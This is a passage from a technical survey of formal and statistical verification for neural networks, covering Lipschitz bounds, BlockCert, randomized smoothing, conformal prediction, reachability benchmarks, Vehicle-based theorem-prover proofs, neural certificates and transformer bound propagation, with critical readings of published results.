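For a ReLU layer, L is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying these norms assumes that the vector one layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer maps (a, b) to (2a, b/2) and the next maps (a, b) to (a/2, 2b), each has L = 2 and the product is 4. But applying both layers returns the original input, so the true constant is 1.

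A joint calculation can take this into account. LipSDP (2019) solves one optimisation problem covering all the layers, but this becomes very slow for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) therefore solves a small problem for each layer and passes a matrix summarising the earlier layers to the next.

Their method also uses local information. In the two-unit network, each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. This product equals the Lipschitz constant where both units are active, because y = 2x₁ there. Where only one unit is active, the constant is √2, and where neither is active, y does not change, so the constant is 0. A program that computes which units can be active near an input can therefore use a smaller constant.

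For a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 units, the product was 5,187 and LipSDP's bound was 3.19. Xu and Sivaranjani's most precise method gave a bound of 0.17 on a ball of radius 1. With 10 units per layer, however, its bound was looser than LipSDP's (16.6 compared with 4.9), presumably because solving the problem layer by layer loses some precision. On a digit classifier trained to be smooth, a faster version of their method certified an average distance 6.14 times as large as the product did.

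A local Lipschitz constant holds only inside its region, so using one in the composition bound requires a proof that the values reaching that part stay in the region, both before and after each swap. The constant must also be a proven upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that CLEVER, which estimates local constants from sampled gradients, does not provide a formal certificate.

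Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder still, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modifies the architecture and limits the weights during training so that a bound exists. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Relaxing the limits enough to match the ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The largest value inside that model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it was operating far from the worst case. The paper combines the components' bounds by simple addition and multiplication, and a joint calculation might give a much smaller bound.

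### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies parts of the language models GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. It applies the composition bound to TinyLlama. A transformer is a chain of similar blocks, and TinyLlama has 22. BlockCert produces a replacement for a block and a certificate containing the errors measured on a set of prompts and digital fingerprints of the files. A small program can reload the files, repeat the measurements and compare the results.

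Andric proved the composition bound in Lean, but the bound requires values of ε_i and L_i that hold for every input, and BlockCert proves neither for a real model. It measures the errors on a few prompts and assumes the Lipschitz condition. Andric describes the certificates as empirical evidence, not as guarantees about unseen inputs.

The replacements also make the task easy. Each one uses the original block's weights, copied into a new file format and run by a different program, so the two versions compute the same function apart from numerical differences. The main experiments therefore test a translation between two programs. A block that had been simplified, or rewritten for people to understand, would probably have much larger errors.

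For the first block of GPT-2 small, the average error on two prompts was about 0.0000002. In a stress test of TinyLlama on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total, an average of 94.5% to 100% of tokens, depending on the block, had an error below the chosen threshold of about 0.01. Andric also certified three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B, with errors of around 0.01.

When Andric rebuilt TinyLlama entirely from replacement blocks, its perplexity of 253.16, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changed by only 0.00006. The values passed between blocks changed more, differing by up to 2.13 in a test with several replacement blocks, while the errors listed for five individual blocks range from 0.002 to 0.041.

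Andric describes those five errors as maxima, but at least one of them cannot be a maximum. The listed error for block 5 is 0.0066, yet about 5% of the block's tokens had errors above the threshold. The figures look more like averages, and the theorem does not apply to averages.

Andric also calculated upper limits on L for the same five blocks, and they range from 160,000 to 600,000. If every block after the first had L = 160,000, the first block's error of 0.002 would contribute more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound.

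In a separate experiment, Andric scaled one component of TinyLlama's block 15 down to a third of its normal strength, hoping to make the model refuse more harmful requests. It refused three of 12 such requests, up from none. The change caused an error of 4.26 at block 15, which grew to 42.23 by the end of the model. The error could not have grown if every later step had L = 1. This suggests that the simple sum of the ε_i, the only version of the bound that would give a useful number here, is not valid for this model.

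BlockCert's certificates are still useful as a record of tests that anyone can repeat. But someone who cares only about the tested prompts doesn't need a theorem, because they could run both models and compare the outputs.

### Adding up failure probabilities

The chance that at least one of several parts fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. If a car's camera system fails on 10% of drives and its brake controller also fails on 10%, then at least one of them fails on at most 20% of drives, so both work on at least 80%.

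Multiplying the success rates instead gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is correct if the failures are independent. If the two parts never fail on the same drive, the true success rate is 80%, and if they always fail together, it is 90%.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent causes a small error in this case but can cause a serious one for backup systems. Two sensors that each fail on 1% of drives would both fail on 0.01% of drives if their failures were independent. If fog causes both to fail on the same drives, they both fail on 1% of drives, a hundred times as many.

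The union bound becomes weak when there are many parts. With 22 parts that each fail 1% of the time, it guarantees that all of them work at least 78% of the time, close to the 80% expected if failures were independent. With 100 such parts, the guarantee falls to 0%, while independent failures would give 37%.

Testing adds a second kind of probability, the confidence that a measured success rate is not just luck. Suppose n independent tests all pass. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = 0.001 gives a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence, because any smaller p would produce n straight passes less than once in a thousand attempts. For 1,000 tests, the limit is 99.3%. If a claim relies on two such limits, the risks of error add up, and the confidence falls to 99.8%.

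### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses such tests to certify robustness. It turns a classifier into a vote: a program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then no change to the input smaller than

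σ Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For example, let σ be 0.5, let a first batch of noisy copies pick a class, and suppose 1,000 further copies all get that class. Then p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 1.23.

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over the network's outputs on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Its robustness proof treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't multiply Lipschitz constants across layers. The noise alone limits how fast the vote can change, because Φ⁻¹ of the winning probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any network, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. The method requires many runs per input, and the guarantee covers the vote, not the original network. Each certificate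 also has a small chance of being false, so someone who certifies 1,000 images at 99.9% confidence each should allow for about one false certificate.

The network inside the vote still affects the size of the certified distances. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that training with added noise lowers a network's local Lipschitz constant, which makes its answers more stable under the noise.

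### When an earlier part changes the inputs

A proof about every input in a set stays valid however often each input occurs, but a measured success rate can change when those frequencies change. For example, a classifier that is always right in daylight and always wrong at night scores 99% if 1% of its test images come from night drives. If an updated route planner later raises that share to 20%, the same classifier is right only 80% of the time.

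A success rate of 1 − α under the old distribution is at least 1 − α − ρ under the new one, where ρ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this form for the guarantees described below. If only the share of night images changes, ρ is 0.19 and the bound is 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80, which is the exact success rate in this case.

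In practice, ρ may be unknown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the contract for a neural component at least state the conditions it relies on, such as sensor quality, the environment and how far the inputs may shift.

Conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to any predictor, shows how easily a system can cause such a shift itself. Suppose a robot predicts where another robot will go, and engineers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs. They use the 95th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5%. In general, for K recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the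 error with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. For about one set in ten, the margin covers fewer than 92% of future runs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version of the guarantee that accounts for this variation between sets, so engineers can choose a larger margin from the start.

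When the robot starts to use the margin, it keeps further away from the other robot, which then moves differently, so the recorded errors no longer represent its behaviour. Binny and Dixit therefore collect new runs, recalculate the margin, and repeat. Suppose changing the margin by d shifts the distribution of movements by at most Ad, and shifting the distribution by w changes the margin by at most Bw. If AB is less than 1, each correction is smaller than the last, and the margin settles at a value that fits the behaviour it causes. In simulations with two and three robots, this raised the success rate by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. Binny and Dixit assume that A and B are small enough for a real controller, although they give reasons to expect such limits under mild conditions.

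Engineers can also enlarge the margin before they deploy a new controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance proportional to how much the controller changes. This keeps the guarantee valid from one version to the next, but it requires a reliable bound on how strongly the surroundings can react.

### ScenicProver

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions about components into one probability for a whole system. Their main example is a simplified emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera measure the distance, and the system uses the median of the three readings. The argument for its safety draws on several kinds of evidence:

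- Lean proofs show that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and that the contracts for the parts imply the contract for the car.
- The radar's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser has the same assumed guarantee when there is no rain or snow.
- Full braking is assumed to slow the car as expected at least 99% of the time, with 99.9% confidence.
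- Simulated tests cover the conditions in which the radar or the laser has no guarantee.

If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within 0.1 metres, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. The tool can therefore skip these conditions, which make up 35% of the simulated scenes, and spend its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours it concluded that the distance reading is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. The union bound then combines this with the assumption about the brakes:

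0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459.

The car therefore keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%.

The published counts raise a doubt about this comparison. Both analyses estimate how often the distance reading is accurate in the same scenario, so their failure rates should roughly agree. Without the sensor guarantees, 220 of 3,594 completed runs failed (6.1%). With them, the tool counted the skipped scenes as passes and recorded 197 failures in 5,519 (3.6%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it accounts for most of the improvement. Perhaps the two analyses drew their scenes differently, or some failures occurred in conditions where the tool assumed the sensors were accurate.

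A second example, a drone flying along a wall, does not have this problem. The drone must keep a safe distance from the wall and the floor but move closer to either one when it is far away. In eight hours of ordinary testing, all 1,752 runs passed, and solving pⁿ = 0.001 gives a lower limit of 99.61% on the probability p of passing. With proofs and assumptions covering 53% of the scenes, the tool ran 1,738 simulations and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes. None failed, and the limit rose to 99.81%.

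People took a long time to write the proofs for the braking system. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which is about as complex, in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement that the tool generates from the contracts, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

Both results apply to the simulated system, with the mix of weather and other conditions that its designers chose. The calculation also treats the sensor guarantees as certain, so the figure of 94.59% does not account for the possibility that the radar is sometimes wrong about wide cars.

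## Networks inside feedback loops

When a network brakes a car, it changes the speed it receives as its next input. A proof about a single run of the network therefore covers only one moment of the drive. To prove that the car never crashes, engineers can calculate where it could be after each step, or find a set of safe states that the car never leaves.

### Following the system step by step

Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible initial states. At each control step, a tool bounds the network's outputs over the current set, then uses the equations of motion to bound where the system could be by the next step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers.

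Each set is an over-approximation, and the next step starts from it, so the sets can grow even while the real system is settling down. Suppose a controller moves an object at position x by m = −x/2 at every step, so the next position is x + m. If x starts between −1 and 1, then 20 steps bring it to within 0.000001 of zero. But a tool that stores separate intervals for x and m loses the relation between them, so its interval for the position grows to ±1.5 after one step and about ±3,325 after 20.

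Practical tools are designed to preserve the relation between the state and the controller's output. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of the shared symbols. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the physical motion as a polynomial plus an error interval. A tool can also split the starting set into smaller boxes and follow each separately.

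*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's competition for such tools. The competition tested CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks, though not every tool on every benchmark. The table gives the best result for each benchmark. The numbers of control steps are calculated from the stated control periods.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
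|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved |
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | Depends on the initial climb rate |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | Proved for one controller, violated for the other |
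| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved for both controllers |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

No tool solved the docking problem, although it has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. The rule is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The growth of the computed set also seems to matter. In CORA's analysis, this set "explodes over time" even though the simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach proved the property for an easier version of the problem, with half the range of starting speeds.

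The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to follow it for 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

Splitting can make up for loose bounds, but it takes time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. Verification time also depends heavily on how the controller was trained. For robot navigation, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

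The result can also depend on how the loop is modelled. Immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and the single-pendulum controller then violates its specification. In vertical collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools modelled only a pilot who always picks the middle one or always picks the worst one. With the worst choice, the property failed for three of the four initial climb rates. For the fourth, the tools proved the property in both cases, but these two cases don't quite cover every sequence of choices.

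None of the controllers has more than a thousand units, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

### A guarantee without a time limit

An invariant avoids the growing sets because only one step needs checking. Let F(x) be the state that follows x. Engineers look for a set I that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and satisfies

F(x) ∈ I for every x ∈ I.

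For an object that halves its distance from zero at each step, the interval I from −1 to 1 is an invariant set, because x/2 lies in I whenever x does. An object that starts in I therefore stays in I after any number of steps.

With a neural controller, F combines the network's weights with physics and ordinary software, and no single tool handles all of these well. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, therefore split the proof. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the software around it and W is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they choose a property ψ of the network and prove

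ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the statement about N, and a person uses a theorem prover, where induction over time is routine, to prove the statement about every f. The second proof does not depend on the weights, so it applies to any network that satisfies ψ.

### A car in a crosswind

Their running example is adapted from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore. A car drives along a straight road and must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. The car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. With all quantities measured sideways across the road, each step works as follows:

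- new position = position + velocity + new wind speed
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + N(new reading, old reading)

The property ψ applies when both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. It requires

|N(new, old) + 2·new − old| < 1.25.

The network must output −2·new + old with an error below 1.25. This target equals −new − (new − old). The first term moves the car back towards the centre, and the second cancels its current drift, including the part due to the wind.

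To see that the car stays on the road, let p be its current position and q its previous one. Without a correction, it would move by p − q again, plus the change in wind speed c. The next position is therefore

2p − q + c + N(new, old).

If the current and previous sensor errors are a and b, the readings are p + a and q + b. Let d be the network's error. Then its output is −2(p + a) + (q + b) + d, and the next position is

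c − 2a + b + d.

The two positions cancel, and the remaining terms add up to less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 in absolute value, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25 of zero, so ψ applies again and the argument repeats. If the car starts in the centre with no sideways speed and no wind, the first step moves it by at most 1, which gives the base case of the induction. The circularity is harmless because each step relies only on earlier ones.

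The four terms add up to the full width of the road. If the sensor could be off by 0.3, its errors would contribute up to 0.9, and the network's error would have to stay below 1.1.

### Between metres and network inputs

The wind proof uses metres, but networks usually train better on inputs scaled to a standard range. Komendantskaya therefore divides the proof into three lemmas. Let e convert real quantities into network inputs, let u convert the network's outputs back, and let ξ be a property stated in the network's own units. In the notation used above, the lemmas are:

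1. ξ(N). The trained network has the property ξ.
2. For every g, ξ(g) ⇒ ψ(u ∘ g ∘ e). With the conversions added, any network that satisfies ξ also satisfies ψ in real units.
3. For every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))). Any component that satisfies ψ makes the whole system safe.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, an earlier paper on the specification language of that name, apply this scheme to the wind example. They convert a reading s between −4 and 4 metres into (s + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1. The limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition on the output y becomes

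2.75 < 16x₁ − 8x₂ + y < 5.25,

where x₁ and x₂ are the scaled new and old readings. An expert on cars would not recognise these numbers, so a mistake in them is easy to miss.

For example, suppose the deployed software scales its readings as if they ranged from −5 to 5. The network then reacts as if every reading were 20% closer to zero than it is. The proofs about the network and the car both remain correct, but they can no longer be combined, because the scaling alone adds an error of up to 0.2 × (2 × 3.25 + 3.25) = 1.95, which is more than the 1.25 allowed.

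Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. Theorem provers can, but someone would have to write ξ by hand, which may involve tens of thousands of inputs for a large network. Developers typically write the specification separately for the training program, the verifier and the theorem prover, then judge informally whether the three versions agree.

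Vehicle generates all three from a single specification, which is written in metres and includes the conversion. It derives the scaled query by algebra and translates any counterexample back into metres. The earlier paper reports proofs in Agda that the loss and the query match the specification, but no such proof for the translation to theorem provers. The 2026 paper proves that this translation is sound, assuming that Vehicle's type checker and related components work correctly.

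### Four theorem provers and a medical device

The 2026 team connected Vehicle to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the wind theorem in each. Each connection needed fewer than 1,000 lines in the Vehicle compiler, compared with about 60,000 for the links to training and verification tools. The choice of prover matters because provers' mathematical libraries differ widely. Agda's standard library, for instance, has no real numbers, so the Agda version uses fractions.

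The team's second example needs calculus, and they proved it only in Rocq. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current drug concentration. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (exp(−k_e t) − exp(−k_a t))

to the concentration. Here k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls.

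The property ψ requires that the concentration just before a dose, plus the peak contribution of the new dose, never exceeds a safe limit. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The contributions of all earlier doses are therefore falling when the patient gets a new dose, so the total stays below the limit. By induction on the number of doses, this holds for treatment of any length and at every moment, not only at dosing times.

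The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. Marabou proved ψ for a small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. As far as Daggitt and colleagues know, this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous-time system with a neural controller stays safe forever.

The theorem rules out overdoses but does not show that the treatment works, because a network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy ψ. The model also treats the body as a single container of blood and assumes that the patient's absorption and elimination rates are known.

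### The answer that nobody checks

Vehicle does not pass the network's weights to the theorem provers. The file it generates for Rocq states ψ(N) as an axiom, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the proof therefore relies on both Vehicle and the network verifier being correct. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also compares a digital fingerprint of the network file with the one it recorded during verification, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network. This check does not detect errors made by the verifier. Proof certificates could address that problem, and the team expects to be able to add them.

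Samuel Teuber, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had used the same decomposition in earlier work with other colleagues. They proved the network's property with a verifier called NCubeV and the rest in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion. Their guarantees also had no time limit. However, they joined the two halves of the proof by hand, a step Vehicle automates, so no program checked that ψ had the same meaning in both.

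NCubeV can handle nonlinear specifications, but Vehicle cannot yet use it or similar verifiers because they do not support the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. The car-following rule is nonlinear because its precondition contains v². Earlier translations of the ARCH benchmarks also need nonlinear specifications, so the 2026 paper has no results on those benchmarks. So far, the evidence for fully joined proofs comes from two small examples.

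### A second network as the proof

In both examples, people worked out ψ and why it keeps the system safe. For many controllers nobody knows how to do this, but engineers can train a second network whose output defines an invariant and have a verifier check it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls the result a neural proof. It consists of a general rule, proved once, and a learned function that satisfies the rule's conditions.

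A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a chosen state x*. It must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region.

Abate compares the Lyapunov function V to stored energy, which keeps falling until the system comes to rest. For the object that halves its distance from zero, V(x) = |x| works, because |x/2| < |x| unless x is 0. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this V is also a network with two hidden units.

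A barrier function B shows that a system never becomes unsafe. Its conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant. Similar rules exist for other goals. For example, a ranking function, which falls at every step until it reaches its minimum, proves that a program eventually stops. If random disturbances affect the system, some rules require the function to fall only on average, and the conclusion may then be a probability.

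Engineers can check such a function by joining the controller, the model of the physical system and the learned function into one large network. The verifier then searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), a learner trains a candidate on sampled states, and a verifier either proves it correct or returns a counterexample for further training. Mistakes by the training program do not affect the guarantee, as long as the verifier is sound.

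This loop gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. Counterexamples also become rare and hard to find, but a single one invalidates the proof.

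Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set as well, sometimes until nothing is left. The conditions that Yang and colleagues check do not prevent this. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that x is safe. They require

h(x) ≤ 0 and V(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever V(x) ≤ 0.

A function that is positive everywhere passes verification, because no state meets the precondition. To keep the set from shrinking, they add a training penalty that expands it to include safe states from which the system enters the set in one step, since those states are also safe in the long run. They also search for many counterexamples at once before calling the slow verifier. With these methods, they produced verified functions for all nine control tasks in their Cersyve benchmark.

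For each task, Cersyve contains one function with only initial training and one that was also fine-tuned. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 12 Cersyve questions. Each proved six properties and found counterexamples to the other six, which presumably belong to the functions without fine-tuning. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved none of the properties, so bounds without case splitting were not enough for any of the proofs.

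Another approach is to train the functions so that they are easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes a form of certified training that covers the whole region with boxes and splits them into smaller ones as training goes on. According to the tutorial, training on counterexamples alone typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce functions that are hard to verify.

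Daggitt and colleagues object that the central part of such a safety argument is "entirely sub-symbolic, and itself unverified". "Unverified" seems too strong, since verifiers checked the Cersyve functions over the whole bounded state space, but "entirely sub-symbolic" is right. An engineer can see from the wind proof why the car stays on the road and how much a worse sensor would matter, but can't learn this kind of thing from a learned function, whose proof also relies on a verifier's unchecked answer.

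### The model of the physical world

All these proofs, whether step by step or by invariant, apply to a mathematical model of the surroundings. In the wind example, a gust that changes the wind speed by 1.5 violates the assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. The model also describes the car only at whole time steps and doesn't specify how it moves between them.

Sometimes the model of the system is itself learned. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor, but it replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which makes verification easier. A proof then shows that the approximation is stable, and extending it to the aircraft would require a bound on how much the network's predictions differ from the aircraft's actual motion.

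When engineers have no reliable equations for a system, they can use records of its behaviour instead. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a certificate on past runs, but the guarantee is statistical and only bounds the probability that the certificate will fail on a new run.

A bounded disturbance can cover some of the modelling error. The unicycle benchmark adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to the acceleration, and the wind example allows any sequence of changes up to 1. A larger bound covers more of the possible real behaviour but leaves less room for the network's own error. Engineers still have to measure whether the real system stays within the bound.

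## What can be proved about transformers and language models

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which lets each token draw information from other tokens, and an ordinary small network. Bound propagation can handle the small network, but attention causes most of the difficulty for verifiers.

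### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Attention layers consist of several units called heads. For each token, a head computes a query q. For every token j that it may draw on, it also computes a key k_j and a value v_j. With d as the length of q, the head then computes

a_j = q·k_j / √d, s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_i exp(a_i), output = Σ_j s_j v_j.

The middle step, softmax, turns the scores a_j into positive weights that add up to 1.

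In a ReLU layer the weights are constants, so the only hard step is the ReLU itself, a function of one variable with a single bend. In attention, the query q and the key k_j both depend on the input, so each score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. Softmax then divides by an uncertain sum, and the resulting weights multiply value vectors that are also uncertain. Huang, Wei and colleagues point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) that such products and quotients do not arise in feed-forward networks.

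If x = t and y = 2 − t, where t lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then x and y both lie in that range. Their product xy equals 1 − (t − 1)², so it lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.81 to 1.21, because it includes cases where both factors are small or both are large.

A plane keeps more of the relation. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) and (x − l_x)(u_y − y) are never negative. Multiplying them out gives

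l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

In the example the lower plane is exactly 0.99 and the upper one is 0.2t + 0.81, which is at most 1.03.

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used these planes in the first method for verifying transformers. The opposite corners of the rectangle give a second pair of planes, which is equally tight on average. Huang and colleagues allow any mixture of the two pairs, since every mixture is a valid bound, and search for the one that works best for the property being verified. In the example, an equal mixture gives a range of 0.99 to 1.01.

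*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses ReLUs to address the same problem. The pointwise minimum of two upper planes a and b is a tighter bound than either plane, but it has a crease where the planes meet, so a verifier cannot pass it on as a linear bound. However, the minimum equals a − ReLU(a − b), and verifiers have many ways of bounding a ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with the line α(a − b) again gives a mixture of the two planes.

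### Looseness from layer to layer

The average gap between the product and either plane over the rectangle is ε_x ε_y, where ε_x and ε_y are half the widths of the two ranges. If loose bounds in earlier layers double both widths, the average gap quadruples.

Suppose several layers in a row each compute t(2 − t), where t is the previous layer's result. The true value approaches 1 very quickly. The interval bound starts with a width of 0.2, which doubles in each of the first four layers to reach 3.2 and then grows faster. After six layers, the bound runs from −28 to 38. Planes avoid this growth here because t cancels, but in a trained transformer much of the relation between the factors does not cancel so neatly.

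Bounding each softmax weight separately also loses information. Suppose three weights lie in [0.4, 0.6], [0.3, 0.45] and [0.25, 0.3]. These intervals alone allow the second weight to be larger than the first. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first and third total at least 0.65, so the second is at most 0.35 and the first token always gets the most attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this constraint into its bounds.

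*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives exact bounds on the softmax-weighted average of token values when each attention score has its own interval. Raising one score moves the average steadily towards that token's value, so its minimum and maximum occur when every score is at one end of its interval. The bounds are exact for this step, but using separate intervals has already discarded any relation between the scores.

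### Results on trained models

Most of the early work concerned small classifiers that decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The usual property to prove is that the label stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words move by up to ε. Bonaert and colleagues introduced a zonotope method for this in 2021. According to Huang and colleagues, it was much faster than the 2020 method but did not prove more. Using their own bounds, Huang and colleagues proved robustness in 85% of the cases where existing methods could not. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their tool, BuFFeT, on 1,400 questions about ten models, including the small language model TinyBERT. It was more precise than the 2020 planes on most of them, but somewhat slower.

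Zhang and colleagues applied their method to models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in its versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The method describes sets by polynomials, so it can represent the product of the query q and the key k_j exactly in the first layer of some models. For later layers, it approximates all the preceding blocks by one linear function plus an error term, which keeps the description from growing at every layer.

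The table gives the percentage of cases certified when every number in every token's embedding can change by up to ε. "Attack limit" is the percentage for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method could certify more. In the first four rows, the property to be proved is that a head keeps giving the most attention to the same token.

| Model and property | ε | Certified | Attack limit |
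|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny, attention in the second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2, next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
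| GPT-2, next token among all tokens | 0.002 | 40.0% | not given |

The share that CROWN could certify fell from 43.5% at GPT-2's first layer to 0.2% at its second, although the attack limit rose slightly. The bounds must have become looser, because the property had not become false more often.

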